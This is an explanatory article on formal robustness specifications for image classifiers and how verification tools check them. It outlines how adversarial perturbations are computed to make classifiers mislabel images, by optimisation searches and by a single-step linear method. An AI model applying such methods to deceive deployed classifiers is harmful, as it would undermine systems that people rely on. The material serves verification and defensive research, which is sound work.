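# Adversarial robustness specifications for image classifiers: keeping the true label ahead under imperceptible changes

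## What does an image classifier compute, and how can a tiny change mislead it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". A robustness specification is a formal requirement that the label stay correct when the image changes too slightly for a person to notice. In 2013 researchers found that even accurate classifiers failed this requirement on almost any image. The failure is partly due to the arithmetic these programs perform.

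### Pixels, scores and probabilities

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel (red, green and blue). Each is a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels is therefore an array of 1,440,000 numbers. The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Researchers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. One step of brightness is then 1/255, or about 0.0039.

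A classifier is a function from that array to a list of numbers, one per label. Researchers call these numbers scores, or logits, and the label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the program multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, with a separate set of weights for each label. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, work through an image of just four pixels with the unscaled values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

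0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum with other weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide's figure of 61.95 leaves out the constant), so the answer is "dog".

A neural network chains many layers of this kind, with a simple non-linear function between layers. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the scores fit a large collection of labelled images. Li and colleagues note that a programmer can write a procedure for sorting a list of numbers but has no obvious way to write one for recognising a cat.

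Most networks finish with a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)).

Softmax turns scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 into probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. It keeps the order of the scores, so the label with the highest score also has the highest probability, which researchers often call the classifier's confidence. Confidence depends only on the gaps between scores. With two labels, a lead of 4.6 points gives 99% confidence, whether or not the leading label is right.

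### The discovery of 2013

It was reasonable to expect accurate networks to tolerate faint changes. A faint change does not turn one kind of object into another, and a network that correctly labels photographs outside its training data seems to have learned something general about the objects in them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this expectation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

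Finding the smallest change is hard, so they approximated it. An optimisation routine minimised the sum of two terms. The first was the size of the change, multiplied by a constant. The second was the network's loss for the wrong label, which falls as the network gives that label more probability. They then varied the constant to look for a small change that still produced the wrong answer. The routine needs full access to the network's weights because it calculates how each pixel affects the loss.

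They ran the search on small networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, and on AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier. They also tried a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some ten million YouTube images, after adding a car detector to it. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and led to a wrong answer. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples, chosen at random, was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

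Random noise misleads a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1, which spans the whole brightness range and leaves the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of the answers correct. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero on the network they were computed for. The effect depends on the direction of the change, meaning which pixels get brighter and which get darker.

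To test whether these weak spots are particular to each network, the team split the MNIST training images into halves and trained separate networks on each half. Changes computed to mislead a network trained on the first half caused a network of the same design trained on the second half to misclassify 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.4% under random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The smallest change that works is therefore largely particular to one network, but a larger change in the same direction often misleads another.

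Szegedy and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the networks' high accuracy on new images. They guessed, without claiming to understand why, that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so numerous that one lies close to nearly every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If every pixel value fed to a linear classifier moves by the same tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, every move raises the score. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.5 and ε is 0.0078, or two brightness steps, the score rises by about 12, far more than the 4.6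 points that separate two labels at 99% confidence. If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the moves cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.2.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. As evidence, they showed that a single step of size 0.007, computed from this linear picture, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. Other explanations have appeared since. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) mentions the possibility that networks rely on image features that do not match human perception. The requirement does not depend on which explanation is right.

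Deliberate attempts to get inputs past a classifier predate the work on images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that newer papers date the field from 2014, and point to 2004 work in which a few changes to the content of a spam email got it past a linear filter and left the message readable. NIST goes back further, to a 1988 paper, and credits a second team, led by Biggio, with independently finding a similar optimisation method in 2013. The image result drew so much attention because the changes were invisible, unlike a spammer's edits, and the classifiers were the best of their day.

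### Why accuracy is not enough

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post from the AI company DeepMind, describes an example of the failure. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel is changed by at most 0.0078, it labels the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence, so the confidence does not reveal the error.

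They call this a bug, meaning behaviour that departs from the specification, which states what a program must do. A sorting routine, for example, must take any list and return the same items in ascending order. If it returns even one list in the wrong order, it is faulty, however many others it has sorted correctly. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes how engineers check specifications formally. They supply a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property that should hold, and a verifier reports whether it does, usually with a counterexample if it doesn't. The race-car picture is this kind of counterexample.

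Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising objects. It would have to define, in terms of pixel values, what counts as a picture of a sloth, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a network. Seshia and colleagues consider a self-driving car's module for distinguishing people from other objects, and ask what its specification could be. They advise specifying the whole car's behaviour instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. A robustness specification avoids the difficulty in another way. It takes the label of one particular image as given and requires only that the label stay the same under small changes. But it covers very little. A classifier could satisfy it around every image in a dataset and still fail on a new photograph of a sloth from an unusual angle.

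Accuracy on a test set, the usual measure of a classifier, does not show whether it meets such a requirement. Accuracy is the share of held-out images that the classifier labels correctly, so it is an average over images much like the training images. One of the MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues made no errors on its training images and misclassified only 1.64% of the test images. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made the same network misclassify every training image.

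Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the small changes that mislead a classifier because there are too many possible changes to try. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to two brightness steps either way, a single image has up to 5³⁰⁷² versions, a number with more than two thousand digits. The test set has 10,000 images. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testing can show that at least a certain number of inputs cause failure, but an engineer who wants security needs to know that at most a certain number do. Choosing the more accurate of two classifiers does not solve the problem either. Biggio and Roli describe a hypothetical pair in which the classifier with higher ordinary accuracy gets worse faster as the changes grow.

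So robustness has to be a separate requirement. For a given image, the classifier must score the true label above every wrong label on every version of the image whose change a person could not see. The true label is the class that the dataset assigns to the original image. An adversarial example is an imperceptibly changed image on which the classifier fails this requirement.

The demand that a classifier keep the true label ahead is easiest to defend for the smallest changes. Ordinary image files keep 8 bits per value and discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to differences below that. The files do record a difference of exactly 1/255, but no one can see it, and Carlini and Wagner made the photograph classifier Inception v3 give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

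### Measuring the size of a change

The first half of the requirement compares numbers, so a formula can express it directly. The second half, that a person could not see the change, is harder to write down, so researchers usually replace it with a limit on the size of the change, called the radius and written ε. Most of the literature uses one of three measures of size.

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and a changed version has values 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76. The change is (0.03, 0, −0.04).

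- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, ignoring its sign. Here it is 0.04.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: square the changes, add them and take the square root. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. Here it is 2.

Comparing two other changes to the same image shows that the three can differ on which change is larger.

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
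|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 | 3 |
| (0, 0, −0.30) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

A limit of 0.04 under ℓ∞ permits the first two changes and rules out the third. A limit of 0.05 under ℓ2 permits only the first. A limit of one changed value under ℓ0 permits only the third change, which darkens a single pixel by almost one-third of the full range. The choice of norm determines which images the requirement covers. Carlini and Wagner use all three norms and say none is a perfect measure of human perception.

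The ℓ0 measure is not strictly a norm, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out. Doubling a change should double its norm, but the number of changed values stays the same. Some authors count changed pixels rather than changed values, so a colour pixel counts once even if its red, green and blue values all change.

If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change grows with the size of the image. A change of 0.0078 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.0078 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.43. Szegedy and colleagues corrected for image size by dividing the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels. Their distortion of 0.058 on MNIST would be about 1.6 without this division.

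## How is the requirement written as a formula?

The formula combines a set of changed images with a comparison between labels. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write it in a single line in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and credit the definition to earlier work by Madry and colleagues.

### The formula piece by piece

Let x be the original image, a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1. Let t be its true label and x′ any changed version. Tjeng and colleagues write G(x) for the set of images that an allowed change can produce. If the limit is an ℓ∞ radius of ε, then x′ belongs to G(x) when every pixel value i satisfies

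−ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε.

These inequalities describe a box with x at its centre and sides of length 2ε. For a CIFAR-10 image the box has 3,072 dimensions, one for each value.

Part of the box may lie outside the range of real images. If a pixel has the value 0.98 and ε is 0.05, the box extends to 1.03, which is brighter than full brightness. Tjeng and colleagues therefore keep only the images in G(x) whose values all lie between 0 and 1. What remains is the perturbation set,

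S(x) = G(x) ∩ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where ∩ means that x′ must belong to both sets.

For the comparison, write pⱼ(x′) for the probability that the classifier gives to label j on the changed image. The true label comes first if pₜ(x′) is greater than pⱼ(x′) for every wrong label j. The requirement is that this happens on every image in the perturbation set:

∀x′ ∈ S(x), ∀j ≠ t: pₜ(x′) > pⱼ(x′).

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ∈ means "in".

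S(x) contains x itself, because a change of zero is within any limit. An image that the classifier already mislabels therefore fails at every radius. Increasing the radius adds images to the set and removes none, so a classifier that meets the requirement at one radius also meets it at every smaller one. Each correctly labelled image therefore has a threshold radius at which the requirement starts to fail. Tjeng and colleagues also state the problem as finding this threshold, by searching for the valid image closest to x that the classifier labels wrongly. A program that can check the requirement at any given radius can find the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

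The formula applies to one image, so to cover a dataset, researchers check it for each labelled image and report the share for which it holds, called the robust accuracy. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a specification as a set of properties, one per labelled image. Each specification in their MNIST experiments used a radius of 0.03 and covered 25 images, a size they chose to keep the experiments feasible and describe as too small for practical use. Even a property for every training image covers little, as Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, where the regions a verifier could certify around MNIST training images contained none of the test images.

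### From probabilities to scores

Verification tools usually work with scores rather than probabilities. This is safe because softmax keeps the order of the scores: it divides exp(sₜ) and exp(sⱼ) by the same total, so pₜ > pⱼ exactly when sₜ > sⱼ. The requirement becomes

∀x′ ∈ S(x), ∀j ≠ t: sₜ(x′) − sⱼ(x′) > 0.

Each wrong label contributes one inequality, which is linear in the scores because it adds one score and subtracts another, without exponentials. It is usually not linear in the pixels, because the network that turns pixels into scores has non-linear layers.

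The order of two "for all" statements makes no difference, so a program can check one wrong label at a time against all the changed images, rather than one image at a time against all the wrong labels. A ten-class problem splits into nine separate checks, and the requirement holds if all nine succeed. Equivalently, the smallest margin in the perturbation set must be greater than zero, where the margin is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

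### An example with two pixels

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the smallest margin. Take an image with two grey pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and a classifier with three labels whose scores are

A = 2p + q, B = p + 2q, C = 1.

The scores for labels A, B and C on this image are 1.6, 1.4 and 1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. The true label is A, and its score is 0.2 higher than B's and 0.6 higher than C's. If p and q are the probabilities of A and B, A's lead in probability is p − q over B and 2p + q − 1 over C.

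If the first pixel changes by u and the second by v, each between −ε and ε, the lead over B becomes 0.2 + u − v. Its smallest value is 0.2 − 2ε, when the first pixel darkens by ε and the second brightens by ε. The lead over C becomes 0.6 + 2u + v. Its smallest value is 0.6 − 3ε, when both pixels darken by ε. The smallest lead over B reaches zero at ε = 0.1 and the smallest lead over C at ε = 0.2, so the requirement holds for every radius ε below 0.1.

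At a radius of 0.12, the worst image for the comparison with B is (0.48, 0.52), where A scores 1.48, B scores 1.52 and C scores 1, so B has the highest score. The worst image for the comparison with C is (0.48, 0.28), where A still leads C by 0.24. No single image has to be the worst for every wrong label, so a program can check the labels one at a time.

An ℓ2 limit, u² + v² ≤ ε², gives a different threshold because neither pixel can move by the full ε unless the other stays still. The lead over B falls fastest when the pixels move by ε/√2 each in opposite directions, which leaves 0.2 − √2 ε and reaches zero at about ε = 0.141. The lead over C shrinks to at least 0.6 − √5 ε, which reaches zero at about 0.268. The requirement therefore holds for ℓ2 radii below about 0.141. Under both measures, the closest tie between A and B is at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.1 from the original image in ℓ∞ and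 0.141 in ℓ2.

The same reasoning works for any linear classifier. Let wᵢ be the weight of pixel i in the true label's score minus its weight in the wrong label's score. For the comparison with B, these differences are 1 and −1; for C, they are 2 and 1. A change δ alters the lead by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. The largest fall that a limit of ε allows is ε times a quantity called the dual norm of w, which depends on how the limit measures size:

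- Under an ℓ∞ limit, every value can move by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The lead falls by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, known as the ℓ1 norm.
- Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging change moves each value in proportion to its weight. The lead falls by ε times the square root of the sum of the wᵢ², so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.
- Under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes, the most damaging change goes entirely to the pixel with the largest weight. The lead falls by ε times the largest |wᵢ|.

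Dividing the original lead by the dual norm gives the threshold radius, provided that the worst image stays within the valid pixel range.

| Limit on the change | Threshold against B | Threshold against C | Requirement holds below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 / √2 ≈ 0.141 | 0.6 / √5 ≈ 0.268 | 0.141 |
| ℓ1 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | 0.2 |

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 linear explanation of adversarial examples is based on the ℓ∞ rule. In a deep network, w changes from one image to another, and finding the smallest margin requires a search or an approximation.

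### Turning the requirement into a search

To show that a classifier fails the requirement, one image is enough. Negating the formula turns each "for all" into "there exists", written ∃, and reverses the inequality:

∃x′ ∈ S(x), ∃j ≠ t: sⱼ(x′) ≥ sₜ(x′).

Any image that satisfies this line is a counterexample, or adversarial example. In the two-pixel problem with a radius of 0.12, (0.48, 0.52) is one. If a program proves that no image satisfies the line, the requirement holds. Tjeng and colleagues use an optimisation solver for this kind of problem. Their method needs a perturbation set made of flat-sided regions, such as the ℓ∞ box.

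Requirements on other kinds of network fit the same pattern. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write a specification as a function F of the network's input x and output y, and require

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in a stated set, with y = f(x).

Here x is any input in the set, such as any permitted changed image, and y is the list of scores. For the robustness requirement, F is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the true label, with a separate F for each wrong label. Qin and colleagues write the linear case as cᵀy + d ≤ 0, where c lists a fixed multiplier for each score and d is a constant added to the sum of the results. To compare A with B in the example, c is (−1, 1, 0) and d is 0. On the original image this gives −1.6 + 1.4 = −0.2, which satisfies the inequality.

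Other specifications are not linear in the outputs. In one example from Qin and colleagues' paper, a network predicts the motion of a damped pendulum. The pendulum must never gain energy, so F is the energy after a time step minus the energy before it. This difference contains the square of the speed. The paper also covers requirements on the meaning of labels, which use the softmax probabilities.

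An attack on a classifier tries to make F as large as possible and succeeds when F rises above zero. Boetius and colleagues use the opposite sign. Their function measures how well the outputs satisfy the property, a verifier looks for its minimum, and the property holds if that minimum is not negative. Readers who move between papers have to check whether positive or negative values indicate a violation.

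### Choices that the formula hides

Authors who agree on the general idea still write requirements that differ in detail. The differences can decide whether a given classifier passes.

At a radius of exactly 0.1, the worst image in the two-pixel example gives A and B the same score. Papers differ on whether a tie meets the requirement.

| Formulation | Condition | If two labels tie for first place |
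|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues, definition in words | The true label's probability exceeds every other | Fails |
| Tjeng and colleagues, formula for a counterexample | Some wrong label scores strictly higher | Holds |
| Geng and colleagues | Every score difference is greater than 0 | Fails |
| Qin and colleagues, general form | F ≤ 0 | Holds |
| Boetius and colleagues | No score is higher than the true label's | Holds |

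Tjeng and colleagues present their two versions as equivalent, which is true except at ties. Similarly, Qin and colleagues describe a score difference "larger than zero" in their introduction, but their general form also accepts zero.

In the example specification for DNNV, a Python-based tool for stating and checking such properties, the order of the labels decides ties. The specification uses NumPy's argmax to find the label with the highest score and requires that label to stay the same. When two scores are equal, argmax returns whichever label comes first in the list, so an A–B tie would pass in the example but would fail if B were listed before A.

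For most classifiers, the choice affects only the exact threshold radius. An extreme exception is a network that gives every label the same score on every image. It is useless, but it satisfies the weaker versions at any radius because it never puts a wrong label strictly ahead. The strict inequality rules it out, as does requiring a small lead, which also protects against rounding errors. Boetius and colleagues used a constant of 0.0001 for this purpose in most of their repair experiments, and 0.01 when they repaired simple regression models by another method.

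The DNNV example also uses strict inequalities for the box of permitted perturbations, so it excludes changes of exactly ε. This hardly matters on a continuous scale, but it can matter for stored images, whose values change in whole steps of 1/255. If ε is exactly 2/255, a strict limit lets each value change by at most one step in either direction, so a CIFAR-10 image has at most 3³⁰⁷² permitted versions instead of 5³⁰⁷².

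Neither Geng and colleagues nor Boetius and colleagues restrict the box to valid pixel values in their formulas. This makes the requirement stricter, because the classifier must also correctly classify inputs that no image file can contain. Suppose the two-pixel classifier receives the image (0.6, 0.05), on which A leads C by 0.25. At a radius of 0.09, the full box includes (0.51, −0.04), where A scores 0.98 and C wins. Pixel values cannot be below 0, so the worst valid image is (0.51, 0), where A wins with 1.02. Restricting the box to valid values raises the threshold from about 0.083 to 0.1.

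**Preprocessing.** A radius is meaningful only together with the scale on which it applies, because many classifiers rescale an image before the first layer. They subtract an average value from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.4, and a change of 0.1 in the pixel becomes a change of 0.4 in the rescaled value. Applying a radius of 0.1 after rescaling therefore tests pixel changes of at most 0.025. The valid range also changes, from [0, 1] to [−2, 2]. If the red, green and blue values have different standard deviations, a single radius in pixel values becomes a different radius for each color after rescaling.

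**Stored images have 8-bit values.** The formula covers every real number between the limits, but an ordinary image file holds only multiples of 1/255. In the example, 0.6 is 153 steps and 0.4 is 102 steps, so A leads B by 51 steps. Moving both pixels one step towards each other reduces the lead by two, so A is one step ahead after 25 moves and one step behind after 26. A radius of 0.101 allows 25 whole steps, so A stays ahead on every stored image, but the real-valued requirement fails because B wins at (0.499, 0.501). Rounding that counterexample to the nearest storable values would push both pixels beyond the radius.

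Proving the real-valued version is therefore sufficient for stored images but not necessary. A counterexample to it shows a fault in the mathematical function, but that fault may not be able to occur in an image file.

**Ranking first does not require a high probability.** In the example the true label starts with a probability of 0.42. Just below the threshold radius it can drop to about 0.38, almost level with B, and the classifier still meets the requirement. With ten labels, a probability slightly above 0.1 can be enough. If an application needs more confidence, a required lead can supply it without making the formula non-linear. Setting d to a positive number κ in the form used by Qin and colleagues gives sⱼ − sₜ + κ ≤ 0, so the true label must lead each wrong label by at least κ. With k labels its probability is then at least

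1 / (1 + (k − 1) × exp(−κ)).

With ten labels, a lead of 4.4 points over each of the nine wrong labels guarantees the true label a probability of about 90%. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the true label can also reach 90% with a smaller lead over one wrong label if the others are further behind.

### Writing the requirement for a program

Programs that check networks need the requirement in a precise computer language. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for the specification language Vehicle, builds it from short definitions that closely follow the mathematics. In the same style, the two-pixel requirement looks like this:

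```
type Image = Tensor Real [2]
type Label = Index 3

@network
score : Image -> Tensor Real [3]

@parameter
radius : Real

valid : Image -> Bool
valid v = forall i . 0 <= v ! i <= 1

near : Image -> Image -> Bool
near v w = forall i . -radius <= v ! i - w ! i <= radius

ahead : Image -> Label -> Bool
ahead v t = forall j . j != t => score v ! t > score v ! j

@property
holds : Bool
holds = forall v . valid v and near v [0.6, 0.4] => ahead v 0
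```

The exclamation mark picks out one entry of a list, and the arrow => means "implies". Label numbers start at 0, so label 0 is A. The definitions `valid` and `near` describe the perturbation set, `ahead` compares the scores, and the last line combines them. Because the comparison uses >, a tie counts as a failure, as in the tutorial. The user supplies the network and the radius when running the check, so the code contains neither.

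For MNIST, the tutorial adds a file of images and a file of labels and applies the property to each image-label pair. It uses the keyword `foreach` so that Vehicle reports a separate result for every image. A "for all" would give one result for the whole dataset, which would be "no" if even one image failed. In the tutorial's sample run, with a radius of 0.005, both images pass.

The documentation for CAISAR, another verification platform, has a more compact version: if x′ is within ε of x in the ℓ∞ norm, then C(x) = C(x′), where C is the classifier's answer. DNNV and CAISAR, like Geng and colleagues, compare the classifier's answer for the altered image with its answer for the original, whereas Vehicle's tutorial uses the label in the dataset.

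Vehicle translates the property into queries for a separate verifier, which searches for counterexamples. A query is a list of conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier looks for an input that satisfies them all. The Vehicle documentation page *Verifying a specification* describes such queries as very hard to write or read by hand, and often extremely large. The box around one CIFAR-10 image alone takes 6,144 inequalities, two for each value.

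Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) describe in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* how a compiler translates the property for a verifier, which can only search for an example and so cannot check "for all" directly. The compiler negates the property, which turns the task into a search for a counterexample, and marks the result to be reversed, so finding no counterexample means that the property is true. The negated comparison is a series of alternatives: the first wrong label scores at least as high as the true label, or the second does, and so on. Many verifiers do not accept "or", so each alternative can become a separate query, which is why Vehicle runs nine queries for each MNIST image.

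The translation also deals with preprocessing. Daggitt and colleagues point out that in DNNV and CAISAR the variables of a specification must enter the network directly or after only a limited range of transformations, so the user generally cannot include the rescaling step and has to state the radius in rescaled units. Vehicle lets the user write the rescaling into the specification, and its compiler inverts it to express the conditions in terms of the network's inputs. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the original pixel is 0.5 + 0.25z, where z is the rescaled value. The compiler can replace the condition 0.5 ≤ pixel ≤ 0.7 with 0.5 ≤ 0.5 + 0.25z ≤ 0.7, or 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.8. For robustness properties, Daggitt and colleagues found that compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which they tested from 100 to 6,000.

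The queries themselves are in a format called VNN-LIB, which many verifiers share. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the current version on 14 December 2025. In it, the search for a counterexample to the two-pixel requirement at a radius of 0.12 looks as follows, leaving out an opening line that states the version:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X real [2])
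  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.48) (<= X[0] 0.72)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.28) (<= X[1] 0.52)))
(assert (or  (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The first block declares a network with two inputs and three outputs. The network is stored in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a common format for trained models. The next two lines give the permitted range of each pixel, and the last line is true if B or C scores at least as high as A. A verifier would report "satisfiable" and could return the input (0.48, 0.52). With the ranges for a radius of 0.09, it would report "unsatisfiable", which means that the classifier meets the requirement.

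*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with the previous version. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and developers of different verifiers supported incompatible variants. It allowed only one network per query, with one input and one output array. It also didn't let the user specify the kind of arithmetic. This matters because a computer runs a network with rounded floating-point numbers, while many verifiers model it with exact real numbers. A proof about the exact network may not hold for the rounded one, especially where two scores are nearly equal.

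In version 2.0 the user declares the type, writing `real`, as above, to explicitly allow rounding to be ignored, or `float32` to request a result about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to the new version, and that VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, would use it in its 2026 benchmarks.

An ℓ2 limit is harder to use with these tools. VNN-LIB includes multiplication, so a user can write the sum of squared changes, but Daggitt and colleagues note that few verifiers support non-linear conditions. According to Vehicle's tutorial, Marabou, the verifier in its examples, works only with linear arithmetic and may be unable to check a property that uses Euclidean distance. The ℓ∞ box needs only a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, which is a practical reason to choose it whether or not it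 matches what people can see.

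## Should the requirement refer to the true label, the model's own prediction or human judgement?

The verification tools described above compare the classifier's label for a changed image with either the dataset label or the classifier's label for the original image. A third option is to compare it with the label a person would give the changed image. All three comparisons give the same result when the photograph is clear, the classifier is correct and the change is tiny. They can differ when the classifier or the dataset label is wrong, or when the change alters what the picture shows.

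### Three reference points

Let h(x′) be the label with the highest score on the changed image x′. Let O(x′) be the label from a labelling oracle, an idealised judge that gives the correct label of any image or says it has none. The oracle is usually a panel of people. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of an adversarial example in earlier papers. Each corresponds to a condition that every x′ in the perturbation set S(x) must meet.

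| Reference point | Condition | Their name for the definition |
|---|---|---|
| True label | h(x′) = t | Corrupted instance |
| Classifier's own answer | h(x′) = h(x) | Prediction change |
| Labelling oracle | h(x′) = O(x′), if the oracle gives a label | Error region |

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a sloth "race car" and gives the same label to every permitted version of the photograph. It meets the requirement that refers to the model's own prediction, but fails the ones that refer to the true label and human judgement.

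A mislabelled image causes a different disagreement. Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test digit that the dataset labels 7 but their method groups with the 1s, and write that such digits look alike to people too. If people would call it a 1, a classifier that keeps answering 1 under imperceptible changes is correct, but it fails the true-label condition because that condition requires the dataset's mistaken answer, 7.

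If the radius is large enough, a permitted change can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A classifier that correctly changes its prediction from 3 to 8 then fails both the true-label and own-prediction conditions, while one that wrongly keeps predicting 3 passes both.

| Case | True label | Own answer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sloth gets the answer "race car" throughout | Fails | Holds | Fails |
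| A 1 has the dataset label 7 and gets the answer 1 throughout | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A change turns a 3 into an 8, and the answer becomes 8 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| A change turns a 3 into an 8, and the answer stays 3 | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Diochnos and colleagues give the assumptions under which the three conditions are equivalent. If no permitted change alters the correct label, the true-label and oracle conditions are the same. If the classifier also labels the original image correctly, the own-answer condition is equivalent too. Their analysis assumes the original image's label is correct, so it doesn't cover mislabelled data.

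To see how far the definitions can diverge, they studied a problem simple enough to calculate exactly. An input is a row of 100 bits, and the correct answer is "yes" if every bit in a certain group is 1. A learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1. For each "yes" example in the training data, it removes from the rule any bit that is 0 in that example. If the group has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one, and the rule continues to require all 100 bits. It is still wrong on only about one input in a million.

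About 50 bits of a random input are 0, so it takes about 50 flips to change the learned rule's answer to "yes". But about 10 of those zeros lie in the group of 20, and flipping just these makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still returns "no". The average distance to a failure is therefore about 10 flips under the oracle definition and about 50 under the other two. With a different algorithm, whose rules used at most eight bits, the three measures nearly agreed for groups of 20 bits or more. These inputs are random bits, and Diochnos and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to images. But the example proves that an accurate classifier can look robust under two of the definitions merely because it ignores changes that alter the correct answer.

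They recommend the oracle definition as the default. A perfect classifier always passes under this definition, whereas under the other two it fails as soon as a permitted change alters the correct label. However, nobody can ask people about every image in a perturbation set, and a verifier would need the oracle written as a formula. The oracle is therefore better suited to deciding whether a radius is sensible than to checking a network.

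Since S(x) contains x itself, the true-label condition holds exactly when the classifier labels x correctly and the own-answer condition also holds. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this to define verified-robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which its answer is proven stable. The true label is the better reference for scoring a classifier on a dataset, because the own-answer condition can hold even when the classifier is wrong. Once the classifier is in use, new images have no labels, so only the own-answer condition can be checked.

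### Should the label stay fixed, or the output?

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four requirements that arise from different ways of training networks. Two concern the true label, and two limit how far the whole output can move. Below, p(x) is the list of outputs, usually probabilities, and the user chooses the constants η, γ and L.

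| Name | Condition for every x′ in S(x) |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | h(x′) = t |
| Strong classification robustness | pₜ(x′) > η |
| Standard robustness | ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖ ≤ γ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖ |

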